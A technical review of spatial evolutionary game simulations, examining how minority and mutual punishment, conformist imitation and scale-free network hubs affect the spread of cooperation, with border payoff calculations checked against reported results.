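Yang and Chen (2018), in *Promoting cooperation by punishing minority*, used a rule closer to group pressure. Players occupy a 1000 × 1000 lattice. Each player and its four neighbours form a group, so everyone belongs to five groups, their own and each neighbour's. Cooperators contribute one unit to the public goods game in each of their groups. In each group, players with the more common strategy then fine each of the others α and share a cost equal to the total fines.

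| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator loses | Each defector loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – |
| 4 | α/4 | α |
| 3 | 2α/3 | α |
| 2 | α | 2α/3 |
| 1 | α | α/4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The rule favours the majority in each group, whether its members cooperate or defect. Where defectors are the majority, they fine the cooperators, which is antisocial punishment. Being in the majority helps a lot in a group split four to one, where each majority member loses a quarter of what the lone minority player loses, but much less in a group split three to two. The same player can punish in one of its groups and be fined in another.

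In an unstructured population with equal numbers of both strategies, this rule would fine cooperators and defectors equally on average, by symmetry. Defectors would keep their usual advantage of 1 − r/5 per group. Any benefit to cooperators when the two strategies start in equal numbers therefore has to come from clustering.

Yang and Chen began with equal shares and used the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. They ran each setting 20 times for a million steps and averaged over the last 10,000. For every r they tried, larger fines led to more cooperation. At r = 3.7, cooperators died out without a fine and took over the whole lattice at α = 0.4.

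They mapped the results in a phase diagram, which shows the outcome at each combination of r and α. It has three regions: everyone defects, everyone cooperates, or the two strategies coexist. As r increases at a small fine such as 0.3, the population passes from defection through coexistence to cooperation, and the share of cooperators rises smoothly. Larger fines lower both the r at which cooperators first survive and the r at which defectors disappear. They also narrow the coexistence region, which is absent above α = 0.45.

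Under larger fines, the outcome changes abruptly as r varies. At α = 0.8, everyone defects when r is just below 3.38 and everyone cooperates when it is just above. Yang and Chen argue that a light fine leaves only a small payoff gap between neighbours, so a player with the locally rarer strategy can sometimes still earn more. Under a heavy fine, such a player almost never can, and whichever strategy gains the advantage late in the run spreads to the whole population. A population near this threshold could therefore lose all cooperation after a small fall in r, with no gradual decline beforehand.

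At r = 3.7 and α = 0.4, cooperators nearly went extinct before they won. Groups made up only of defectors first spread over nearly the whole lattice and then disappeared. During roughly the first 100 steps, groups in which defectors fined cooperators outnumbered groups in which cooperators fined defectors. Yang and Chen note that a larger fine hurts cooperators at this stage but later helps the surviving clusters expand. In the final state at r = 3.7, groups with a punishing majority of cooperators outnumbered those with a punishing majority of defectors only when α was above about 0.25.

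### How far the border estimate can be trusted

To explain why larger fines help, Yang and Chen estimated the average payoff difference between cooperators and defectors at a border:

$$P_C - P_D = \frac{3r}{2} + \frac{17\alpha}{24} - 5.$$

The method comes from Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*. It considers only two processes at the border and assumes that the others are too rare to matter. The formula can be rebuilt by looking at a step in the border and adding up what three players there earn over their five groups:

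| Player | Earnings over five groups |
|---|---|
| Cooperator at the corner of the step | 3r − 5 − 35α/12 |
| Defector at the corner, next to it | 2r − 35α/12 |
| Cooperator behind the defector's corner, on the straight row | 4r − 5 − 3α/2 |

The corner cooperator and the corner defector pay the same fines, so the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is r − 5, which is negative for any r below 5. The cooperator on the straight row pays much less in fines than the corner defector, and its payoff is higher by 2r − 5 + 17α/12. Yang and Chen's formula is the average of these two differences.

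Without fines, the formula turns positive at r = 3.33, so clusters of cooperators should expand above that value, but in the simulations cooperators still died out at r = 3.7. With α = 0.8, the formula turns positive at r = 2.96, but the jump in the simulations comes at r = 3.38.

To test the border more directly, Yang and Chen also started some runs with one large block of cooperators next to one large block of defectors, with r = 3.5. At α = 0.8, the border stayed smooth and the cooperators advanced. At α = 0.2, the border became ragged and the defectors broke the cooperators' block into pieces, even though the formula gives cooperators a lead of 0.39.

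The formula leaves out processes that favour defectors, such as the spread of defection from a one-player gap in the cooperators' front row. At r = 3.7 and without fines, a defector in such a gap earns 9.6 and the cooperators on either side of it earn 6.8, so they will nearly always become defectors if they compare earnings with it. Ragged borders have many gaps like this.

The formula does capture how the threshold moves. It predicts that a fine of 0.8 lowers the required r by 0.38, and in the simulations the threshold fell from above 3.7 to 3.38, a drop of at least 0.32. The formula therefore explains why larger fines help, but it should not be used to calculate how large r must be.

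The formula from Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness. They applied it to a case where every cooperator fines defectors, defectors never fine anyone, and the cooperators in each group share the whole cost. The cooperators' payoff minus the defectors' is then 3r/2 − 5 − 5α/24, where α is the fine, so a larger fine hurts cooperators. At r = 4 the formula gives cooperators the advantage for any fine below 4.8, but in the simulations a fine of 2 was enough for defectors to win.

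### Why one rule has a best fine and the other does not

Under mutual punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, the best fine is moderate unless the temptation is very small or cooperators start as a large majority. Under minority punishment in the public goods game, the larger the fine the better. The border arithmetic does not account for the difference. Applying the same two comparisons to the three rules gives the following effects of a fine on cooperators' lead over a defector at the corner of a step:

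| Rule | Lead of the corner cooperator changes by | Lead of the cooperator on the straight row changes by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual punishment, prisoner's dilemma | 0 | +α | +α/2 |
| Minority punishment, public goods game | 0 | +17α/12 | +17α/24 |
| Only cooperators punish, public goods game | −29α/12 | +2α | −5α/24 |

The bottom row differs because different players pay for the fining. A cooperator at a corner belongs to one group with four defectors and no other cooperators. If only cooperators punish, it loses 4α in that group from fining all four. Under minority punishment, the four defectors fine it, and it loses α. So cooperators at the border do better when defectors can fine them than when only cooperators punish. Chen and colleagues call the effect of their rule "smaller is better". *Punish, but not too hard* describes an earlier model in which harsh fines also backfire.

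Under the two symmetrical rules, however, a larger fine helps cooperators at the border. The limit on useful fines under mutual punishment must therefore arise elsewhere, most likely in the early rounds. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the limit disappeared when 80 per cent of players started as cooperators, which is consistent with cooperators otherwise failing to survive the start. If so, cooperators would also have the advantage at the borders under high fines, provided large enough clusters formed.

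The remaining question is why cooperators in Yang and Chen's model survive the early rounds under heavy fines. Small clusters fare no better in the group game. At r = 3.7, each member of a 2 × 2 block of cooperators earns 0.56 less than a defector beside the block even without fines, and each unit of α widens that gap by 2.5, compared with 1 under mutual punishment.

The size of the lattice may matter more. Yang and Chen's lattice has a million players, while Yang and colleagues' standard one has 10,000. If half the players start as cooperators, the larger lattice should contain about 15 blocks of 4 × 4 cooperators by chance, and the smaller one most likely contains none. When the border favours cooperators, a single surviving cluster is enough to take over the whole lattice, given time. Yang and colleagues' check on 40,000 players would still be too small to reveal this, since the expected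 number of such blocks is only 0.6. However, Yang and Chen's example with α = 0.4 also ended in full cooperation on a lattice of 40,000, so a million players were not necessary, at least at that fine.

The range of fines may also explain the difference in results. Yang and Chen's example of a severe fine is 0.8, a level at which mutual punishment also brings full cooperation when b = 1.1. The harm from mutual punishment is clearest at 1.5. The noise levels also differ (0.5 against 0.1). Running mutual punishment on a million players with a fine of 1.5, or starting it from two large blocks as Yang and Chen did, would show whether there is a best fine because of the rule or because the lattices were small. Until then, the advice to keep fines moderate is safest for small populations in which cooperators make up at most half the players at the start.

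### Other games and other targets

The mutual fine has a more mixed effect in the snowdrift game. In *Role of mutual punishment in the snowdrift game* (2015), it raises cooperation when the temptation is small and lowers it when the temptation is large. At moderate temptations, one size of fine again produces the most cooperation. With large fines, the share of cooperators drops suddenly from 1 to 0 as the temptation passes a threshold.

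The usual one-parameter version of the game shows why. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns b, that cooperator earns 2 − b, and two defectors earn nothing. Without fines, an unstructured population settles at a share of cooperators equal to 2 − b, so cooperators are the majority only when b is below 1.5. With a mutual fine α below 0.5, the share becomes (2 − b − α)/(1 − 2α). For α = 0.2, it rises from 0.70 to 0.83 at b = 1.3 and falls from 0.30 to 0.17 at b = 1.7. The fine increases the share of whichever strategy was already more common, and a large enough fine eliminates the other.

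Yang and Fu (2020), in *A punishment mechanism in the spatial public goods game with continuous strategies*, let players choose how much to contribute. The lowest contributors in each group pay a fine, and the others share the cost of imposing it. Because only low contributors are fined, defectors can no longer punish cooperators for being different. When fewer than half of a group pay the fine, cooperation rises, and a larger fine raises it further. When more than half pay it, cooperation falls below the level without punishment, and a larger fine lowers it further.

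The division of costs would explain why the turning point is one half. If the punishers' total cost equals the total of the fines, as in Yang and Chen's model, then when one member of a group of five is fined α, each of the other four loses α/4. If three members are fined, the two highest contributors lose 1.5α each, more than the α lost by each person they punish. A rule that fines low contributors can thus still discourage contributing if too few people are left to share the cost.

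In *Peer pressure and incentive mechanisms in social networks* (2018), only defectors feel peer pressure, and it comes from the cooperators in their group. Cooperation prevails when the pressure plus any rewards exceeds the effective cost of cooperating, and larger groups make the pressure stronger. Because the pressure never falls on cooperators, it doesn't put them at risk the way mutual and minority punishment do.

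On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, rewarding players β for every neighbour with the same strategy is equivalent to fining both players β whenever two neighbours differ. Each player's reward is 4β minus β for every neighbour who differs, and the constant 4β cancels when the Fermi rule compares two players' payoffs. The equivalence fails when players have different numbers of neighbours, because those with more neighbours can collect more rewards. Tang, Jing and Yu (2021), in *Conditional Neutral Reward Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attach conditions to the reward and also find that it promotes cooperation.

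All these models fix the size of the fine in advance. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) lets the strength of punishment change with the share of cooperators, and a separate parameter sets whether punishment favours cooperation, is neutral or works against it. Some settings lead to full cooperation or full defection depending on the starting conditions, as a fixed fine does. Others lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, or to cycles in which cooperation and punishment rise and fall.

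## Simulations in which some players copy the majority

Social pressure can also change the copying rule, so that some players do whatever most of their neighbours do. Szolnoki and Perc simulated this on a square lattice with the weak prisoner's dilemma, four neighbours and a noise level of K = 0.1. Yang and colleagues used the same settings to simulate mutual fines, so the two sets of results are easy to compare.

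### The conformists' rule and its effect

Every player starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. A random share q of the players are conformists for the whole run, and the rest are payoff-driven and use the Fermi rule. When a conformist's turn comes, it counts the neighbours n who share its current strategy. If it has z neighbours in all, it switches to the other strategy with probability

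$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[(n-z/2)/K]}.$$

This is the Fermi rule with numbers of neighbours in place of payoffs. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, a conformist almost always switches strategy if only one neighbour shares its strategy, and switches about once in 22,000 turns if three do. If two do, it switches with probability one half, because it does not count itself.

Szolnoki and Perc ran simulations on lattices of 10,000 to 100,000 players for up to 100,000 steps and averaged 400 runs per setting. Without conformists, cooperators die out when the temptation to defect, b, exceeds 1.037. When a large enough majority of players conform, cooperators dominate up to a b of about 1.5. If everyone conforms, b has no effect because no one considers payoffs, and the population is equally likely to end in full cooperation or full defection.

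At intermediate temptations, cooperation therefore rises as q grows, then falls back towards 50 per cent as q approaches 1. In an unstructured population, the same mixture of players never averages more than 50 per cent cooperation, so the gain on the lattice must come from how the players are arranged.

### Who straightens the border and who moves it

In a typical run, with b = 1.45 and 81 per cent conformists on a 100 × 100 lattice, defectors spread quickly from the random start until only one small, compact cluster of cooperators remains. Its edge is smooth, unlike the ragged edges of clusters in a purely payoff-driven population, and stays smooth as the cluster grows to fill nearly the whole lattice.

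The two copying rules have different effects along that edge. The table gives the chance that a player switches strategy in one turn at b = 1.45, calculated from the model's rules. Payoff-driven players compare earnings with one of their four neighbours, picked at random, so even a certain gain leads them to switch only if they happen to pick the right neighbour.

| Position of the player | Conformist (either strategy) | Payoff-driven cooperator | Payoff-driven defector |
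|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight stretch of border | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| At a step in the border | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Jutting out alone into the other side | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Alone among the other strategy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Conformists treat the two strategies alike in every row. They behave like people in the majority model of opinions, so in a population of only conformists, the borders between the strategies become smoother but don't tend to move in favor of either one.

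The payoff-driven players determine which way the border moves. On a straight border, a payoff-driven defector switches whenever it compares itself with the neighbor across the border, which happens a quarter of the time, while a payoff-driven cooperator almost never switches. New bumps on a straight border are therefore almost always made of cooperators.

Szolnoki and Perc estimated the balance between the two sides from what happens at steps, assuming that payoff-driven players are rare. Let W(d) be the Fermi probability of copying a neighbour who earns d more. A defector at the corner of a step earns 2b and can copy a cooperator on the straight row next to it, who earns 3. A cooperator at the corner earns 2 and can copy the corner defector, who earns 2b. If one of the two corner players is payoff-driven and the other is a conformist, who switches with probability ½, the share of cooperators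 changes as

$$\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} = \left[W(3-2b)-\tfrac12\right]+\left[\tfrac12-W(2b-2)\right].$$

In the first bracket the payoff-driven player is the defector, and in the second it is the cooperator. The conformists' halves cancel, because they move the step equally often in both directions. What remains is W(3 − 2b) − W(2b − 2). Since W always rises with the payoff gap, the two terms are equal only when the gaps are equal:

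$$3-2b=2b-2,\qquad b=1.25.$$

The equation predicts that cooperators gain ground when the temptation b is below 1.25 and lose ground when it is above, whatever the noise level. This explains why the outcome flips so sharply from cooperation to defection when most players are conformists, but the predicted threshold is much too low. At b = 1.45, where the equation clearly favors defectors, cooperators took nearly the whole lattice in the run above.

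The likely reason is that the equation covers only existing steps and leaves out the straight stretches, where payoff-driven players create new ones. Suppose a payoff-driven defector on a straight border has just become a cooperator. It now forms a bump in the border, and it returns to defecting in three-quarters of its turns. But the defectors on either side of it now have two neighbours of each kind, and if they are conformists, each becomes a cooperator in half of its turns. By this count, the bump widens before it collapses in about 57 per cent of cases. Defectors have no matching way to start a bump, so a steady supply of new cooperator bumps can offset some losses at the steps.

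This also suggests why the limit in the simulations lies near 1.5. At b = 1.5, a corner defector earns 3, the same as the cooperator on the straight row. Above that value, payoff-driven defectors at a step rarely switch to cooperation, so they stay behind as the border passes. A defector left in the cooperators' front row gives the conformists beside it two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, and defection can then spread along the row.

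### The donation game

Szolnoki and Perc repeated the simulations with the stricter donation game, in which a cooperator who meets a defector earns 1 − b, a loss of 0.2 at b = 1.2. Cooperators can hardly survive in this game on a lattice without conformists, but with a large enough share of conformists they again dominated over a wide range of temptations. As q approached 1, average cooperation again fell to about half.

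The same border calculation applies to this game, except that a cooperator at a corner earns 4 − 2b instead of 2, and one on the straight row earns 4 − b instead of 3. The two payoff gaps are now equal at b = 8/7, or about 1.14, so the range of b in which steps favour cooperators shrinks by nearly half. In one sense, conformists make more difference here than in the weak game, because there is almost no cooperation without them.

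### The same mixture in another simulation

*The Influence of Conformity and Global Learning on Social Systems of Cooperation* (2025) includes an independent simulation of the same mixture, with 100 runs of 10,000 steps for each setting on a 100 × 100 lattice. It reproduces the main result that cooperation rises with the share of conformists, for temptations up to about 1.4.

It also reports that when everyone is a conformist, some runs end in full cooperation, some in full defection, and some with both strategies still present. Surface tension can explain the runs in which both strategies remain, because a stripe that wraps all the way round the lattice has straight edges and no corners, so the conformists along it have no reason to switch. When the temptation and the share of conformists are both high, some runs end with cooperators dominant and others with defectors dominant. An intermediate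 average in that region may therefore reflect how often each outcome occurs rather than a mixed population.

Even when cooperators win, a few defectors can survive without spreading. A payoff-driven defector surrounded by conformist cooperators earns 4b, more than anyone near it, so it has no incentive to switch. Its neighbours each see three cooperators and one defector, so they keep cooperating.

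The two simulations give different results for the case with no conformists and b = 1. Szolnoki and Perc report 64 per cent cooperation, whereas every run in the 2025 simulation reached full cooperation. This may be because all players in the 2025 model collect their payoffs at the start of a step and then update one after another, while Szolnoki and Perc recalculate payoffs at every update. Figures such as 1.037 or 1.5 depend on the simulation procedure, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

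### Players who weigh both payoff and popularity

Dividing a population into pure conformists and pure payoff-seekers is convenient but rather artificial. Yang and Tian (2017), in *Enhancement of cooperation through conformity-driven reproductive ability*, gave every player both motives. A player i picks a random neighbour j and copies it with the usual Fermi probability multiplied by a weight

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp[(z_i/2-N_j)/H]},$$

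where z_i is the number of i's neighbours and N_j is the number of them, including j, who use j's strategy. H sets how steeply the weight rises with popularity, and a small H means a steep rise. With four neighbours the weights are:

| Steepness parameter H | 1 of 4 neighbours uses the strategy | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
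| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.550 |

At H = 10, a strategy's popularity hardly matters. As H grows without limit, the weight approaches one half for every player, which only slows copying. At H = 0.01, a player never copies a strategy that only one of its neighbours uses, however high its payoff.

Yang and Tian ran the weak prisoner's dilemma on a 100 × 100 lattice for 100,000 steps with K = 0.1, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With H at 0.3 or below, cooperators took over the whole lattice when the temptation b was below a threshold. With H = 10, they did not, even at b = 1. At b = 1.01, cooperation increased with the steepness of the weighting. At b = 1.05 and 1.09, it peaked at an H of about 0.2.

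To see why, they started some runs with cooperators on one half of the lattice and defectors on the other, at b = 1.05. With H = 0.3 the border stayed smooth and the cooperators advanced. With H = 10 it became ragged, and the defectors broke the cooperators' block into small pieces. With H = 0.01 the border barely moved.

The weights in the table explain the standstill. A defector on a straight border has one cooperating neighbour, looks at it in a quarter of its turns, and would gain by copying it. It does so about once in 115 turns at H = 0.3, about once in 600 at H = 0.2, and effectively never at H = 0.01. The influence of popularity has to be strong enough to keep the border smooth, but if it is absolute, defectors who would gain by cooperating never switch. The same problem appears in Szolnoki and Perc's model when no payoff-driven players are left.

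Yang and Tian also counted the cooperating neighbours of players along the borders, meaning those with at least one neighbour of the other strategy. The average began at 2 and fell to about 1.6 as defectors spread. At H = 0.3 it then rose to 3.1, but at H = 0.01 and H = 2 it ended below 2. They argue that once the average passes 2, cooperation is the local majority at the border and the popularity weight starts to favour it.

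That is plausible for the moment of crossing, but the final value of 3.1 is probably more a result of the cooperators' victory than a cause of it. On a long straight border, cooperators have three cooperating neighbours and defectors have one, so the average is 2. A single defector inside a cluster has four cooperating neighbours, each of which has three cooperating neighbours, so the average is 3.2. An average of 3.1 therefore suggests that by the end most of the remaining border players were cooperators around a few scattered defectors.

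Other ways of mixing the motives lead to similar results. Lin, Li and Chen (2025) let each player use the conformist rule with some probability. According to the American Institute of Physics, even a very low probability was enough to maintain a stable number of cooperators, and their share rose with that probability, whatever the benefit of cooperating.

### Conformists in the public goods game

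The evidence from group games is more mixed. Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli (2016), in *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, put conformists and payoff-driven players on a square lattice of up to 10,000 players. Each player belongs to five groups of five and the noise level is K = 0.5, both as in Yang and Chen's model of minority punishment. Conformists adopt the local majority's strategy with a probability that depends on the size of that majority.

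Without conformists, defectors win when the multiplication factor r is below about 3.75, cooperators win when it is above 5.49, and both strategies survive in between. Conformists narrow this range of coexistence, mostly by lowering its upper limit. When they make up more than about 80 per cent of the population, full cooperation needs an r of only about 4, and coexistence almost disappears. The lower limit falls below 3.75 only when conformists exceed 85 per cent, and even then defectors win below about 3.6.

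| Multiplication factor r | No conformists | Intermediate share of conformists | Almost only conformists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | At the edge of coexistence | Defectors win, at q from 0.2 to 0.7 | Either side may win, from about q = 0.8 |
| 4.0 | Both strategies survive | Cooperators win, from about q = 0.8 | Either side may win, from about q = 0.92 |
| 5.25 | Both strategies survive | Cooperators win, even at fairly low q | Either side may win, from about q = 0.93 |

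The top row shows that conformity does not always help cooperation. At r = 3.75, a payoff-driven population can only just sustain some cooperators, and adding a moderate number of conformists eliminates them. Because cooperators are a small minority, most conformists see a defecting majority and join it. With 90 per cent conformists, cooperators and defectors each win about half of the runs.

Javarone and colleagues conclude that conformity drives the population towards one uniform state, and that at intermediate shares this is the state closest to what payoffs alone would have produced. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, reach much the same conclusion with a different rule. They placed 1,000 players on a ring, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, and gave each player its own fixed weight on payoffs and the rest on conformity. A player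 copies a randomly chosen neighbour with a probability that combines payoffs and conformity according to these weights. The payoff part counts only if the neighbour earns more. The conformist part is the share of the neighbourhood, including the player, that uses the neighbour's strategy.

Players can thus still switch to a minority strategy, but less than in proportion to its numbers. If one of a player's four neighbours differs from it, the player picks that neighbour a quarter of the time, and the conformist part then equals one fifth. If all four differ, the player always picks one of them, and the conformist part equals four fifths. The combined conformist effect is therefore sixteen times as strong with four differing neighbours as with one.

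Without conformity, cooperators on the ring died out at r = 2 and below. At r = 3 a run ended either in full defection or in a high level of cooperation. At r = 4 and above cooperators were the great majority, but a few defectors always remained, because players without conformity copy only those who earn more, and a lone defector or an adjacent pair always earns more than its neighbours. Even a small weight on conformity made these defectors switch, which led to full cooperation at r = 4 and above. When most players were strongly conformist, every run at r = 3 eventually reached full cooperation too. At r = 2 and below, conformity made the population reach full defection sooner.

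Together with Javarone and colleagues' results, this suggests that conformity reinforces whichever strategy payoffs and clustering already favour, cooperation or defection, and eliminates what remains of the other. Huang, Li and Jiang (2023) address both effects in *Dual effects of conformity on the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*. According to Manfredi and colleagues, the model in that paper separates informational from normative conformists. In social psychology, informational conformists follow others because those others may know better, and normative conformists follow others in order to belong.

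A person who copies the majority to find out what works would stop if it visibly worked badly, but the conformists in Szolnoki and Perc's model never do. Manfredi and colleagues describe a 2019 public goods model by Fang, Xu and colleagues that includes conformists who consider how well players are doing before they follow the majority. These conformists helped cooperation considerably by helping many small clusters of cooperators survive and stopping defectors from forming one large cluster.

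### Copying the majority compared with fining

Majority copying and symmetrical fines both straighten the border between cooperators and defectors, though neither favours cooperation in itself. Under fines, a player who juts out across the border is fined more than the players around it, so payoff-driven neighbours stop copying it, whereas under conformity that player gives up its own strategy. In both cases, cooperators then spread because they earn more along a smooth border.

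In the weak prisoner's dilemma, conformity supports cooperation at higher temptations than fines do. Yang and colleagues found no fine that brought full cooperation above a temptation of b = 1.27, while a large majority of conformists let cooperators dominate up to about b = 1.5 in games with the same noise and number of neighbours. A conformist's choice does not depend on b, so a higher temptation affects only the few payoff-driven players. With fines, temptation affects every player, and the fine has to rise with it until it is large enough to destroy small clusters of cooperators.

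In the public goods game, the advantage is reversed. A minority fine of 0.8 lowered the r at which cooperators win from above 3.7 to 3.38. Conformists sharply lowered the upper limit of coexistence but barely moved the lower one, and moderate numbers of them hurt cooperators near the lower limit. Strong pressure of either kind removes coexistence, so a small change in r can switch the whole population between cooperation and defection.

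Having too many conformists fails for a different reason than setting too large a fine, because it leaves too few people who respond to the higher earnings from cooperation. A sufficiently large fine can also remove a lone defector by making it earn less than its neighbours, but conformists cannot remove a payoff-driven defector this way. Fines cost something while both strategies are present, whereas conforming has no direct cost, though conformists may miss out on better earnings.

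### What a lattice cannot show

All these results depend on players copying the same few neighbours they play with. *The Influence of Conformity and Global Learning on Social Systems of Cooperation* tested a version in which players still played with four neighbours but chose whom to copy from the nearest 12, 24 or 40. As this number grew, the borders became rougher, because players could copy strategies from beyond them, and cooperation needed a larger share of conformists. A modest widening sometimes helped. At temptations above about 1.4, with at least 80 per cent conformists, cooperators did well when players chose from the nearest 12 or 24, but not 40.

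When players looked at random members of the whole population, the benefit mostly vanished. On average, cooperation did not dominate at any temptation above 1, and large random samples only moved the outcome towards an even chance of either strategy winning. Someone who conforms to what is common online or in the news is closer to this version than to the lattice. Molleman and colleagues found that conformity hindered the spread of cooperation between groups, but this apparent conflict has a similar explanation, since their groups had no internal borders for conformists to straighten.

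Small departures from a regular network also matter. When Manfredi and colleagues rewired 5 per cent of the links on their ring to make a small-world network, conformity barely changed the average level of cooperation at any r. Clusters on that network were less compact, and smoothing their edges helped cooperation less.

The lattice models above also fix in advance which players conform. Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, criticise this assumption and let players copy one another's way of learning as well as their strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma with a negative sucker's payoff, conformists then gave cooperators no noticeable extra help, and defectors took over soon after a random start. This seriously qualifies the donation game result, in which conformists could not change how they learned.

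On a lattice, every player has the same four neighbours and therefore the same influence, so it makes no difference which players conform. In *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, players differ in influence, and cooperation does better when the most influential players follow payoffs and only less influential players conform.

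## Simulations on networks with a few highly connected members

On a scale-free network, a few hubs have far more links than the other players, whereas on a lattice every player has the same number of neighbours. When players on a scale-free network have four links on average, half of them have only two. Cooperation there depends largely on what the hubs do, so the effect of social pressure depends on how it acts on the hubs.

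### How hubs come to cooperate

Most simulations add up a player's payoffs over all its links. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, a hub with 200 links, half of them to cooperators, earns 100 if it cooperates and 150 if it defects, while a neighbour with four links earns at most 6. Payoff-driven neighbours therefore tend to copy the hub whichever strategy it uses, and the hub hardly ever copies them.

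A cooperating hub meets more cooperators as its neighbours copy it, so its earnings rise towards 200. A defecting hub earns less as its neighbours copy it, because it has fewer cooperators to exploit. When only three cooperators remain among its neighbours, it earns 4.5, less than a cooperator with a handful of cooperating neighbours. If the hub then copies a cooperator, its neighbours follow, and the hub has no reason to switch back.

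Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, found that cooperators dominated on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players at every temptation up to 2, as long as the sucker's payoff, which a cooperator gets from meeting a defector, was not negative. Making that payoff negative harmed cooperators more than raising the temptation did. Links between hubs also helped cooperators. In the Barabási–Albert model, the oldest members become hubs and tend to be linked to one another. When Santos and colleagues kept each player's number of links but randomised who was linked to whom, cooperators still did well but eliminated defectors for fewer combinations of payoffs.

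*Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) gives an example that suggests why links between hubs help. It follows the best-connected player in a network with eight links per player on average, at b = 1.35. This hub began as a defector, and within a few rounds the cooperating share of its neighbours fell from about half to about 30 per cent. The hub then copied a cooperator, its neighbours began to switch back, and the share rose and stayed high. A defecting hub with 200 links still earns 81 when 30 per cent of its neighbours cooperate. Since players in this model never copy anyone who earns less, the cooperator that the hub copied must have had many links too.

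### What happens when hubs conform

Peña and colleagues gave every player both ways of copying, so no player is permanently a conformist. In each round, each player looks at one random neighbour. With probability 1 − q, it compares payoffs and copies the neighbour only if the neighbour earns more, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. With probability q, it conforms, copying with a probability equal to the share of its neighbours who use the observed neighbour's strategy minus the share who use its own, or never if the result is negative.

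The simulations used the weak prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, on rings and on scale-free networks with the same average number of links per player. They covered values of q from 0 to 0.5, with 50 runs for each setting.

On rings, as on lattices, conformity increased cooperation and let it survive at higher temptations to defect. On scale-free networks with an average of four links per node, it increased cooperation at every temptation only when q was below 0.3. With more conformity, or with an average of eight links, it reduced cooperation at medium and high temptations but not at low ones. With eight links, scale-free networks lost their usual advantage once q reached 0.2, supporting about as much cooperation as rings. Conformity also reduced cooperation on scale-free networks in the snowdrift game when cooperating was relatively costly, and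 it sometimes eliminated cooperators who would otherwise have survived.

At b = 1.35 with an average of eight links per member, the share of cooperators rose slowly to about 90 per cent in runs without conformity, whereas each run with conformity went quickly to full cooperation or full defection. The averages don't show this difference in how the runs end.

This happens because a cooperating hub that looks only at payoffs is safe from its poorly connected neighbours, but a conforming hub can copy any of them. Suppose that 60 per cent of its neighbours defect. When it conforms, it looks at a defector with probability 0.6 and copies it with probability 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it switches in 12 per cent of those rounds. At q = 0.1, it switches about once in 83 rounds. Peña and colleagues describe a run at this value of q in which the largest hub began as a cooperator and switched to defection at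 around the hundredth round. The cooperators around it disappeared soon afterwards.

Conformity does more harm to cooperators because their share falls in the first rounds of most simulations, before clusters or hubs can help them. Most of a hub's neighbours are then likely to be defectors, and a hub that conforms would tend to defect too. Without conformity, a cooperating hub would keep its strategy through those rounds and draw its neighbours back to cooperation.

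### Adding payoffs up or averaging them

Szolnoki and Perc repeated their simulations with fixed conformists on scale-free networks with an average of four links per player, and the result depended on how they counted payoffs. When they added up each player's payoffs, conformists made almost no difference to cooperation or slightly reduced it. Szolnoki and Perc point to the risk that a defecting hub is a conformist. Once its neighbours have copied it, it agrees with the majority around it, and falling earnings no longer give it a reason to change. When they divided each player's payoff by its number of links, conformists helped cooperation much as they had on the square lattice.

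They did not publish figures for summed payoffs. "Slight harm" is still compatible with the stronger result of Peña and colleagues, who also found that, at four links on average, a little conformity helped and more of it hurt. In their simulations, conformity did clear damage at eight links.

Averaging payoffs removes most of the benefit of hubs for cooperation. Cooperation then falls to roughly the level of a regular network, so conformists have more room to increase it. Although conformists help when payoffs are averaged, a population with averaged payoffs and conformists does not necessarily cooperate more than one with summed payoffs and no conformists.

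Summing payoffs assumes that an extra link costs nothing to keep. Masuda, in *Participation Costs Dismiss the Advantage of Heterogeneous Networks in Evolution of Cooperation*, charged each player a fixed cost for every game, in populations of 5,000 with eight links on average. This changes nothing on a network where everyone has the same number of links, because everyone bears the same total cost. At a cost of 0.3, less than a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation, the scale-free network had more cooperation than a regular network only for temptations below about 1.4. At a cost of 0.6 the limit was 1.1, and at a cost of 1 the advantage vanished. Above a cost of about 2, hubs copied their poorly connected neighbours, and the final share of cooperators stayed close to the starting share whatever the temptation.

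The table shows how much this choice affects the earnings of a hub with 200 links when b is 1.5 and 30 per cent of its neighbours cooperate. The third row, which applies the mutual fine that Yang and colleagues used on lattices, is calculated from the payoffs, not simulated.

| How payoffs are counted | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns | Most a player with four links can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
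| Summed | 60 | 90 | 6 |
| Summed, with a cost of 0.5 per link | −40 | −10 | 4 |
| Summed, with a mutual fine of 0.5 | −10 | 60 | 4 |
| Averaged per link | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

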